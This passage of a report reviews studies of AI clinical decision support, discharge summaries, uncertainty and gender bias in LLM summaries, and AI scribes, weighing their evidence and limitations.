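Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that showing several options takes attention away from the patient. Some physicians in their experiment complained about conflicting suggestions, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. In the 2023 study, clinicians also rated cases as harder when they saw a chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. The chart always came last, though, so tiredness may have contributed.

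In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in radiology. They had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases with no AI, a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that diagnosis in 63.3% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it wasn't. With a single diagnosis, the figures were 25.0% and 30.6%. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

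The amount of text can't fully explain the difference, because the step-by-step reasoning was nearly as long as the list, and radiologists who saw it did best, at 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. A list may be harder to use because the reader has to weigh several competing answers instead of checking one argument.

Suggesting several options can work well when they are similar. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, asked 402 physicians whether to keep a patient's current plan or to add or switch to an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Physicians who saw one such drug chose it in 44.0% of decisions, while those who saw two or more chose one of them in 62.1%. An earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite: offering a second drug reduced the share of physicians choosing any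 drug from 47% to 28%. In the 2025 trial, the drugs were all acceptable and had similar risks and benefits, so a physician could decide on the type of drug without worrying much about which one. Options for a sepsis patient may conflict, such as giving more fluid and removing it.

### Choosing the wording

For complex sepsis cases, the evidence favours naming one treatment over listing treatments to avoid. It doesn't establish that physicians would decide better with the software than without it. The experiment left out routine cases, so the formats may rank differently for those.

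A descriptive flag makes more sense when staff must choose between two actions, the wrong one could seriously harm the patient, and staff can't tell from the case in front of them whether the model is biased. Decisions about calling the police meet all three conditions. Decisions about restraining a patient, which Adam and colleagues mention as a parallel, might too. The hospital would have to accept that staff will also pay less attention to the flag when it is right. It would still need to check the model for bias, because a flag can be as discriminatory as an instruction.

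Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the single recommendation first and letting physicians open further options. They also suggest marking cases the software identifies as complex. They tested neither idea, but marking complex cases would at least warn physicians about the patients for whom the software's advice is least reliable.

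## What hospital chart summaries leave out

Doctors can check a treatment recommendation against the patient's record, but a chart summary is harder to check because they often read it instead of the record. One common type is the hospital course summary, the part of a discharge document that describes what happened during the stay. A doctor who treated the patient signs it, and it then goes to a family doctor or specialist who may know nothing else about the admission.

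*Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that more than fifteen years of research have found that discharge reports written by people are often incomplete, late or vague about what should happen next. An AI draft could therefore leave things out and still be better than a report written by a person.

### Drafts by email at Stanford

From August to October 2025, Stanford researchers tested a system called MedAgentBrief on a 24-bed unit with 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients. Each morning the doctors received an email with a draft summary for every patient, which they could use, edit or ignore, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

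Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe how the system produces a draft:

1. An LLM writes a first version from the admission note and the latest progress note, in which doctors record how the patient is doing.
2. It works through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds important information from each, and tags every addition with the note it came from.
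3. It looks for claims that the notes don't support, then turns the tags into links to the notes.

The last step checks the draft against the notes for hallucination, which is content that the raw case does not support. If the LLM misses a finding in the second step, no later step checks the notes for it.

The errors in the pilot fit this design. The system, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and doctors used AI text in 57% of the final documents, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They also gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in only 2. They rated 88 of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, and reported no severe harm. That leaves 11 with some potential for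 mild harm. (Stanford's news story gives 21, which would bring the total to 110.)

The sample could understate or overstate the real error rates. Doctors had used 88 of the 100 drafts, although they used none of the AI's text in 43% of all discharges. If they ignored some drafts because the quality was poor, the real rates were higher. But doctors may be more likely to fill in a feedback form when they have found something wrong, which would make the real rates lower.

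Comparison with an older study suggests that hallucinations have declined much faster than omissions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), 42% of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information, most often from the physical examination or the patient's account of the illness. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so the size of each change is uncertain.

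The doctors at Stanford liked the tool and thought it saved more than ten minutes per summary, but time logs showed it saved three at most. Ten of them answered a survey before and after using it, and their average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. The fall could have other causes, because the survey was small and had no comparison group. The researchers think checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one.

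### Missing plans and missing doubts

According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the items missing from the summaries were events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A hospital can fix these omissions by running the software later in the day and giving it more of the record. Other details were in the notes, but the model did not identify them as important, which is harder to fix.

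By content, the omissions fell into three categories, which TechTarget quotes from the published study:

- plans for stable chronic conditions that had barely changed during the stay
- diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses that the draft conveyed incompletely
- details that the draft mentioned but that deserved more emphasis

If a summary omits a competing diagnosis, the next doctor may never consider it. Omitting a plan for stable high blood pressure is less serious and may do little harm if the family doctor already manages the condition.

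Suppose the hospital admits Mrs Hall and treats her for pneumonia. On the second day, a doctor writes that pneumonia is likely but that a clot is still possible, and plans a scan if she is no better by morning. She improves a little, and nobody orders the scan. The summary mentions the pneumonia, the antibiotics and her improvement, but not the possible clot, which the hospital doctors never ruled out. A week later she is breathless again, and her family doctor wonders whether the pneumonia has come back. Had the family doctor seen the second-day note, he or she would have known to test for a clot as well.

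The order in which MedAgentBrief reads the notes might contribute to this. The first version of the summary draws on the latest progress note, and by the end of a stay doctors often write as though the diagnosis were settled. A doubt from the second day then has to be added to a summary that may already present the diagnosis as certain. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The one draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm also contained an omission. It noted that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day course of treatment was complete. The oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A later doctor could easily have concluded that the patient was still being treated for the original infection. A summary can therefore mislead without containing a false statement, although two independent reviewers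 decided that this draft posed no risk.

The researchers were somewhat reassured that doctors could identify the omissions on review, and that the omissions did not change immediate decisions about care. But the count could include only omissions that a doctor noticed. If the doctors noticed omissions in four out of five of the drafts that had them, about 31 of the 100 drafts had omissions. If they noticed them in half, 50 did.

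### How researchers count what is missing

A reviewer can find hallucinations by checking each sentence of a summary against the chart, but to find omissions she has to read the chart itself and decide what the summary should have included. Doctors can reasonably disagree about that.

In a study of 30 Stanford patients by Grolleau and colleagues, a senior physician chose three key facts that a good summary of each patient must contain, such as a new diagnosis or an appointment to remove a small skin cancer. Ten LLMs then voted on whether each AI summary included each fact. GPT-4o's summaries contained 48% of the key facts when it wrote them in a single step and 65% when it used the three-step process.

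To check the LLM jury, the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority view of seven physicians. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.67 for a single physician judged against the other six. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, the jury agreed on about 92% of the facts and the single physician on about 87%. The difference could be due to chance, but the jury was not clearly worse than one physician, and it is much cheaper to use every day.

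However, this method can miss some omissions, because the physicians chose the key facts from the discharge summary that a doctor had originally written. If that doctor left out the competing diagnosis, it couldn't become a key fact, and no AI summary would lose a point for omitting it. Three facts are also very few for a stay of up to two weeks.

Omission rates also depend on whether researchers count facts or summaries. If each summary should include three key facts and a system misses each fact 35% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of its summaries will lack at least one. Under the same assumptions, a system that leaves a key fact out of 25% of its summaries misses only about 9% of the facts. A hospital that compares two products by their advertised omission rates needs to know which kind of rate each company is using.

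Automatic scoring can also penalise the wrong things. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, tested summaries of the symptoms, medication and vital signs that patients record in a cancer care app. Clinicians from Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, compared the summaries with the patients' data and mostly gave them 4 or 5 out of 5. When another LLM rated 103 summaries, its completeness scores varied more than its scores for any other quality. The researchers found that most of the low scores arose because the summary did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

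The clinicians' complaints were more useful than the favourable ratings. They complained of dosing errors, which the researchers traced to medication information the app had not given the model. They also complained of outdated data, because the summaries did not make clear what period they covered. In both cases, a summary could accurately reflect its input and still lack information the reader needed. The researchers all worked for Careology, which makes the app, and the summaries were based on patients' own entries rather than hospital charts, so the ratings are weak evidence about discharge summaries.

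#### The cost of one missing finding

MED-OMIT, a benchmark for medical summaries, tests whether a missing fact changes the differential diagnosis. By that standard, omitting Mrs Hall's swollen calf is serious, unlike omitting her childhood tonsillectomy.

Bayes' theorem can express this as a change in probability, as it did for the swollen calf. A finding's likelihood ratio is the number by which it multiplies the odds. Suppose Mrs Hall's family doctor would put the chance of a clot at 10% from the hospital's summary. The nursing notes record that her oxygen level fell sharply when she walked to the bathroom. If this happens in 50% of similar patients with a clot and 10% of those without one (both figures are invented), its likelihood ratio is 5. A doctor who also read the nursing notes would raise the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%.

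A doctor who reads only the summary keeps her estimate at 10% at best. If she assumes that the summary would have included a fall in oxygen, she will conclude that none occurred. The likelihood ratio for the finding's absence is 50 ÷ 90, or about 0.56, which lowers her estimate from 10% to about 6%. Her assumption becomes more reasonable as summaries become more complete, so a rare omission in a very good summary could mislead her more than the same omission in a poor one.

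A test that considers only the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases the patient might have, misses other kinds of harm. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, warns that a fluent summary may omit an allergy, an earlier treatment that failed or a relevant negative finding. A penicillin allergy would rarely change the differential diagnosis, but leaving the allergy out of a summary could kill the patient. The test would also score the completed antibiotic course at Stanford as unimportant.

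### AI summaries against doctors' summaries

At Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, hospitalists and primary care physicians compared AI and human discharge summaries for 60 hospital stays of 7 to 21 days. They preferred the AI summary for 95% of the stays and noted fewer missing details in it, according to Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* (2026). The primary care physicians, who have to act on the summaries, also found the AI versions more useful for coordinating follow-up care.

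AI may have the greatest advantage on long stays, since a tired doctor is unlikely to reread three weeks of notes before writing a summary. Clinicians had also helped design the AI's approach so that it would capture what doctors need after discharge. But despite the fewer omissions, the reviewers found no significant difference in how severe or likely any harm from the errors would be, though 60 stays may be too few to show one.

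Comparing two summaries also reveals some omissions more easily than others. A reviewer will see at once if the AI's summary mentions a new kidney problem and the doctor's doesn't, but if both leave it out, she has to find it in the notes. Head Topics does not say whether the Stony Brook reviewers also read the notes.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians rate one-line summaries for 99 visits without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. In the study's preprint, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, the AI summaries scored 3.69 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' summaries scored 3.25. Completeness was still the AI summaries' lowest score. The physicians'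 summaries gave more context but sometimes left out key details.

*Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* used 20 cases from children's orthopaedics and found that human authors did better, with one of the largest gaps in the description of the accident. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and the AI's summary received the higher average rating in only 25 of 70 cases. Reviewers found 11 incidents of error in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. These studies covered different kinds of patients and summaries, so they don't show whether AI summaries in general omit more than doctors' do. A hospital should therefore test the product it intends to buy on its own patients.

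Average ratings can hide the summaries most likely to cause trouble. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared AI and physician versions of the notes that emergency doctors write for the team taking over a patient. On a scale of 1 to 5, the AI notes averaged 4.00 for completeness and the physicians' notes 4.16. But 8% of the ratings for AI notes were a 2, compared with 2% for physicians' notes, and neither received a 1. One bad note can make a handoff go wrong, so the fourfold difference in poor ratings is more worrying than the small difference in averages.

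#### When fewer edits mean better text

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, measured the quality of summaries by how much text doctors changed to bring them to a set standard. For 100 general medicine admissions, the doctors edited an average of 31.5% of the text in the LLM's summaries and 44.8% in the physicians' summaries. By this measure, the LLM's summaries were better.

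That is a reasonable reading, but doctors also leave text alone when they don't notice what is wrong with it. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents did the editing and attending physicians then reviewed the notes. The attendings rated the summaries that began as AI drafts as more complete but flagged more inaccuracies in them. William Small, the study's lead author, told Becker's that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. If so, the percentage of text that doctors edit depends partly on how convincing the summary is.

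### Links from the summary to the notes

After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI summary to the clinical note it came from, and MedAgentBrief has similar links. These links make it much quicker to check a sentence, such as one that calls a patient's heart valve disease severe when the cardiologist wrote "moderate".

Links to the source notes are less useful for finding omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the summary to link from. A reader may still find one by accident. If the family doctor clicks on "received antibiotics" and opens the second-day note, she may see the doubt about a clot a few lines further down, but clicking on "improved" may only open the final note, which tells her nothing more.

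Either way, the doctor has to click a link, and neither Becker's nor epocrates gives a figure for how often doctors do. According to epocrates, the Stanford doctors never reported a citation error, which could mean that the links were accurate or that few doctors opened them. The time logs don't show which, because doctors who saved at most three minutes could have spent the remaining time carefully checking the notes or rewording. Hospitals could record when doctors open the links and the original notes, then see whether those who do find more omissions. Until someone publishes such figures, the links are evidence only that checking is possible.

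### The reader who wasn't there

At Stanford, the doctor who received a draft had usually been looking after the patient, so she might remember discussing a clot with a colleague and notice that the draft did not mention it. The family doctor has no such memory and cannot tell from the signed summary that a diagnosis is missing. The pilot's safety ratings therefore came from well-informed readers, and no one asked the doctors who later received the discharge summaries whether they had been misled.

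Hospital doctors do not always know their patients well. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the Stanford researchers, found the drafts most helpful for patients with long, complex stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. In one case, a draft drew her attention to anaemia that was not central to the admission but that the patient's primary care team needed to know about. She might otherwise have left it out. The draft helped her, but patients she has only just met are also those for whom she is least able to notice if a draft has left out something else.

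*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used software that summarises a chart before an appointment. Most of the feedback was positive. When physicians reported problems, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, even though a missing detail is harder to detect. In one hallucination, the tool changed "moderate" valve disease to "severe", which could have led a physician towards the wrong treatment.

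Breast surgeons had a better opportunity to find the gaps because they used AI to turn PDFs of patients' outside records into a history for the first visit. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that the summaries were clear and mostly accurate but not thorough enough in 45% of cases, and that clinicians had to correct errors in 40%. The pilot did not show that the tool reduced clinicians' mental effort. Doctors' ratings of their mental effort did not fall significantly in the Stanford pilot either, although their exhaustion scores did.

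The best time to catch an omission is therefore before discharge, while someone who remembers the patient can still correct it. Grolleau and colleagues propose asking the clinician to name a few critical facts about each patient and having the LLM jury check whether the draft includes them. If she named the facts before reading the draft, her list would reflect what she remembers rather than what the software selected, as in the clinician-first order for diagnosis. Asking her which diagnoses the team considered but never ruled out would address the most serious of the three kinds of omission. This question would help least when the doctor writing the discharge summary had first met the patient that morning, but the hospital could then ask a colleague who had cared for the patient all week.

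## How the wording of a summary can change a judgment

A summary can contain every important finding and still lead the reader towards one diagnosis, depending on what it puts first, what it stresses and how firmly it states a doubtful point. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan illustrated this in a 2024 JAMA viewpoint by asking ChatGPT, using GPT-4, to summarise a small sample of clinical documents with the patients' identities removed. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, ChatGPT listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history when given the same prompt and the same discharge documents.

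Goodman and her co-authors also asked for summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, sometimes mentioning a concern about a heart attack and sometimes about pneumonia. The summaries differed with the concern in clinically meaningful ways. A summary of Mrs Hall's history might start with the cough and the hazy patch if her doctor mentioned pneumonia, or with the long drive and the swollen calf if the doctor mentioned a clot. This can help a doctor check one suspicion. But she may take the summary as independent support for it, as she may when an AI has read her list of diagnoses, and a colleague who never saw the prompt may take it for a general account of the patient.

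According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), summaries of the same record vary because LLMs are probabilistic and because there is no single correct answer to which facts a summary should include or in what order. A hospital could reduce the randomness so that a record always produced the same summary, but that summary could still give every reader the wrong emphasis.

In one of the article's examples, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary wrongly added "fever", which might be enough to make a doctor settle on pneumonia. Checking the summary against the report could reveal that error, but not misleading emphasis. Goodman and her co-authors also warn that a summary's length, organisation and tone could "nudge clinician interpretations". They illustrate this risk but did not measure how doctors responded, which they said would take clinical studies.

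### A true label in the triage record

A study that did not involve AI gives better evidence that a few accurate words can affect care. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 to 104 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and had come in short of breath. Before the physician saw them, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

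A patient with heart failure may be breathless because of that condition or because of something else, such as a pulmonary embolism. The researchers compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for age, severity of heart failure and several risk factors for blood clots.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
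| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Pulmonary embolism found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Pulmonary embolism found within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

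Physicians tested about a third fewer patients for clots when the label mentioned heart failure. If those patients really had fewer clots, the 30-day rate should have been lower too, but it wasn't. The confidence interval allows for a rate at most about a fifth lower, which would explain only part of the drop in testing. Ly and colleagues conclude that the label may have anchored physicians on heart failure and delayed the diagnosis of clots.

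The evidence for the delay itself is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Only about 4,400 visits had the label, and doctors found a clot in the department in an unadjusted 0.05% of them, or about two patients. At the rate for the other visits, they would have found about eleven. The researchers also did not know whether later diagnosis harmed anyone.

Nurses also did not assign the label at random. JournalFeed notes that 43.6% of the patients with the label had earlier admissions for worsening heart failure, against 25.5% of the others. It also notes that some of the tests counted as tests for clots have other uses. A smaller comparison of closely matched patients gave similar results, but it could not rule out differences missing from the record. Some patients may have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart trouble had returned, in which case that account, rather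 than the label, anchored the physician's judgment.

Every patient in the study had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure, so the label moved a fact already in the record to the front. An LLM makes the same kind of change when it opens a summary with "72-year-old man with heart failure". The physicians in the study then met and examined their patients, but this evidently did not cancel the label's effect.

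The effect can't be assumed to be the same size for AI summaries or for other groups of patients. A doctor may trust software more or less than a nurse who has just seen the patient. A summary also has room for facts that support a different diagnosis, such as an earlier clot. Of the patients studied, 97.5% were men, and the average age was 72.

Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the general signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. A hospital could instruct an LLM to write summaries this way, but a doctor treating a breathless patient needs to know if the patient has a history of heart failure. JournalFeed argues that the problem lies in how doctors respond to the information. Putting the symptom first and the known diagnosis later might keep the benefits of both, though the study did not test this.

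### The same record for a man and a woman

A researcher can test wording more cleanly by changing one detail of a record and seeing what else changes in the summary. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with the patient's gender. The 617 records, from a London local authority, were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, each between 200 and 500 words long. Rickman used Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, to write a second version of each with the gender switched. He excluded records that would not make sense after the switch, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length.

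Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, while Gemma's showed the most. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, often to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments.

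These extracts come from Gemma's summaries of matched records:

| Record about a man | Same record about a woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |
| "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

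Software that scores the tone of text rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Because care services go to people according to need, a more positive summary could lead to a woman getting less help.

The differences came mainly from leaving out or softening women's health problems. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term absent from the original. A care manager who checked a woman's summary sentence by sentence might therefore find nothing false in it. As with the biased hotline advice, the care manager could not detect the difference from a single case.

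The average gap was small. Gemma's summaries used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, or one extra word for men in every five or six summaries. The pairs in the table are striking partly because they are unusual. Rickman did not measure what care anyone received. He expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some, but not all, of the impression a summary leaves.

Both 2024 models were small, and newer ones may behave differently. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content, so the model's good result here may not hold for other kinds of text. A hospital or council could run the same test on its own records before choosing a model.

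### From "possible" to definite

A summary can also change how certain a diagnosis sounds. Suppose 40% of patients whose scan report mentions "possible pneumonia" turn out to have it. A doctor who reads only "pneumonia" in the summary has less reason to look for another cause, although 60% of these patients have one.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often LLMs make such changes. They collected 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 statements in which a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of" showed how sure the writer was. They sorted the phrases into five levels, from a condition that was definitely absent to one the writer only wanted to check for. Three LLMs then turned each document into a handoff summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

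Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and rewrote roughly two in five statements as definite. Instructions to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this. Some of the apparent failures may be faults in the benchmark, because human reviewers found only 82% of its extracted statements correct. The researchers also favoured documents with many kinds of uncertainty and used relatively cheap models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), so the failure rate could be lower in ordinary use.

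Preserving every doubt in a summary would create a different problem. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers planted unconfirmed diagnoses in patients' records and had an LLM summarise the records. A clinician co-author who didn't know which records had been altered agreed in 14 cases that the record did not support the planted diagnosis. In seven of these, the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of a control version. The clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. This is one person's opinion, but the mechanism is plausible. A passing "possible clot" is much more prominent in a five-line summary than in a record of thousands of lines.

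The order of information in the source may also influence the summary. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarise news interviews and product reviews for *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* The overall tone changed in 21.86% of cases, and 5.94% of the summaries resembled the opening third of the source clearly more than the middle. Following the opening isn't always a fault, because a product reviewer may well put the main point first. In a hospital record, though, the opening often contains the first impression, which for Mrs Hall was pneumonia. The study included no clinical text, so how often this happens with patients' records is unknown.

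Doctors' own summaries are not neutral either. In the blinded comparison of one-line emergency summaries, reviewers preferred the AI's version for 50.5% of visits and the physician's for 38.4%, and the AI's wording was often more neutral. But neutral wording is a drawback if it removes a useful hint about what worried the doctor.

### Measuring the effect on decisions

None of these studies gave clinicians differently worded AI summaries of the same facts and recorded their decisions. A limited search for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none. The closest was *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, which randomly varied whether GPT-4o's versions of discharge instructions had key passages in bold and whether they contained planted errors. It measured readers' trust, not clinical decisions. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language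 Models*, physicians reviewed charts with or without an AI summary, which tests the effect of having a summary, not of how it is worded. Some of them ignored the summaries entirely after noticing what looked like minor inaccuracies, so doctors who distrust a summary may be less influenced by its emphasis but also lose its benefits.

In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) were still calling for research on how AI should present information to doctors, such as whether bullet points work better than short summaries with the key information in bold.

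An experiment on order could use two summaries of Mrs Hall:

- Five days of breathlessness and productive cough, temperature 37.9 °C, hazy patch at the right lung base. Left calf 3 cm larger than the right. Nine-hour drive ten days ago.
- Nine-hour drive ten days ago. Left calf 3 cm larger than the right. Five days of breathlessness and productive cough, temperature 37.9 °C, hazy patch at the right lung base.

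Both summaries contain the same facts in almost the same words, so omissions could not explain a difference in how many doctors order a scan for clots. For each of several patients, each doctor would see one randomly chosen version and could open the full record with one click. Other pairs of summaries could state a diagnosis with different degrees of certainty or put different findings in bold.

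A test of summary wording should include patients with and without a clot, because wording that makes doctors scan everyone has not helped them tell the two groups apart. It would also need another group of doctors who work from the record alone, to show which version of the summary moved decisions away from what doctors would have chosen without one.

The triage study gives a rough idea of the numbers required. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

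decisions per version = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of doctors who order the test after reading each version. With shares of 13.4% and 8.8%, the formula gives about 730 decisions per version. The total, about 1,460, is only slightly more than the sepsis treatment experiment collected from its 228 physicians. The required number would change somewhat if each doctor judged several patients.

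A hospital network could then vary the order for real patients, as long as both versions were accurate and acceptable to doctors. The trial would need about 10,800 visits per version to detect a change in diagnosed clots as large as the one in the triage study, from 0.23% to 0.08%. The departments in that study recorded about 13,500 eligible visits a year, so a network of that size could finish in under two years.

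## Notes drafted from a recorded consultation

A doctor who doubts a chart summary can check the notes behind it. When an ambient scribe has drafted one of those notes from a conversation, there may be no recording to check it against. Once the doctor signs the note, later doctors and any software that summarises the chart will treat it as the record of what happened. Abridge, one US supplier, handles more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

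### From the conversation to the signed note

Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, describes how a scribe works in her family practice in New Jersey. Other products follow much the same steps:

1. The doctor asks the patient's permission and starts recording, often with an app on her phone.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript and labels who is speaking.
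3. An LLM picks out what belongs in a medical note and sorts it under standard headings, such as the patient's account, the examination and the plan.
4. The doctor reads the draft, edits it and signs it.

An AI scribe differs from older dictation software because it selects what goes into the note. In Medical Economics (2026), the physician Robert Wachter describes a patient who mentions chest pain, tells a story about a grandchild's soccer game, and then mentions shortness of breath. A scribe can leave out the story and put the two symptoms together.

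An AI scribe also has to work out what the speakers finally meant. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint in which Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded that the splint had been applied.

The recording could settle such questions, but Gordon writes that most systems delete it, along with their own copy of the note, after a set period. The scribe that the Permanente Medical Group introduced for 10,000 physicians and staff in October 2023 kept no audio, according to an abstract reposted by Ethical Psychology (2025). Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it may soon leave the signed note as the only account of the visit.

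### What a scribe can't hear

The AI researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that scribes can document only what someone says aloud. He said their notes underrepresent nonverbal cues, worries that the patient raises in passing, and examination findings that the clinician doesn't mention.

Information is lost at different stages. The microphone can't pick up a patient's pallor, and it didn't pick up Mrs Hall's calf measurement. It does pick up a long pause before "yes, I take them every day", but the pause usually disappears when software turns the speech into text. The transcript may include the passing worry, but the LLM may still leave it out of the note.

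Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told KFF Health News that Abridge's AI scribe misses emotional tone. He said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say (HealthDay, 2026). Suppose a patient talks for ten minutes without a break, jumping between a new business, an old quarrel and a plan to move abroad. A scribe might write that he "reports starting a business and considering relocation". Each fact would be correct, but the note would make him sound calm and organised, and the next clinician could miss the mania.

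Boyer's account is one clinician's experience, and he and his colleagues correct the notes. Abridge told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, ratings and comments, though these reveal only the problems that clinicians notice.

A doctor can get some of the missing information into the notes by saying it aloud. If the junior doctor had said "left calf three centimetres bigger than the right" while measuring Mrs Hall's leg, the scribe could have included it. But a doctor who suspects that a patient is drunk, or is being hurt by the husband sitting beside her, can't reasonably say so aloud and has to remember to type it in afterwards.

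### Eleven scribes and eighteen clinicians

In April 2026, Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration published a comparison of AI scribes and human note-takers in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They recorded five simulated primary care visits, with actors as the patients. The visits covered acute back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacist's consultation and a nurse's follow-up for heart failure. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers then wrote notes from the recordings.

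Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, for a maximum of 50. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. Federal Practitioner gives the scores for back pain, and epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives those for chest pain and heart failure:

| Case | Clinicians' notes | Scribes' notes | Gap |
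|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

A score of 20.3 is an average of about 2 out of 5 per quality. Across all the cases, the scribes scored lower on every quality, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination. The largest average gaps were in thoroughness (1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), according to HealthDay's April 2026 report.

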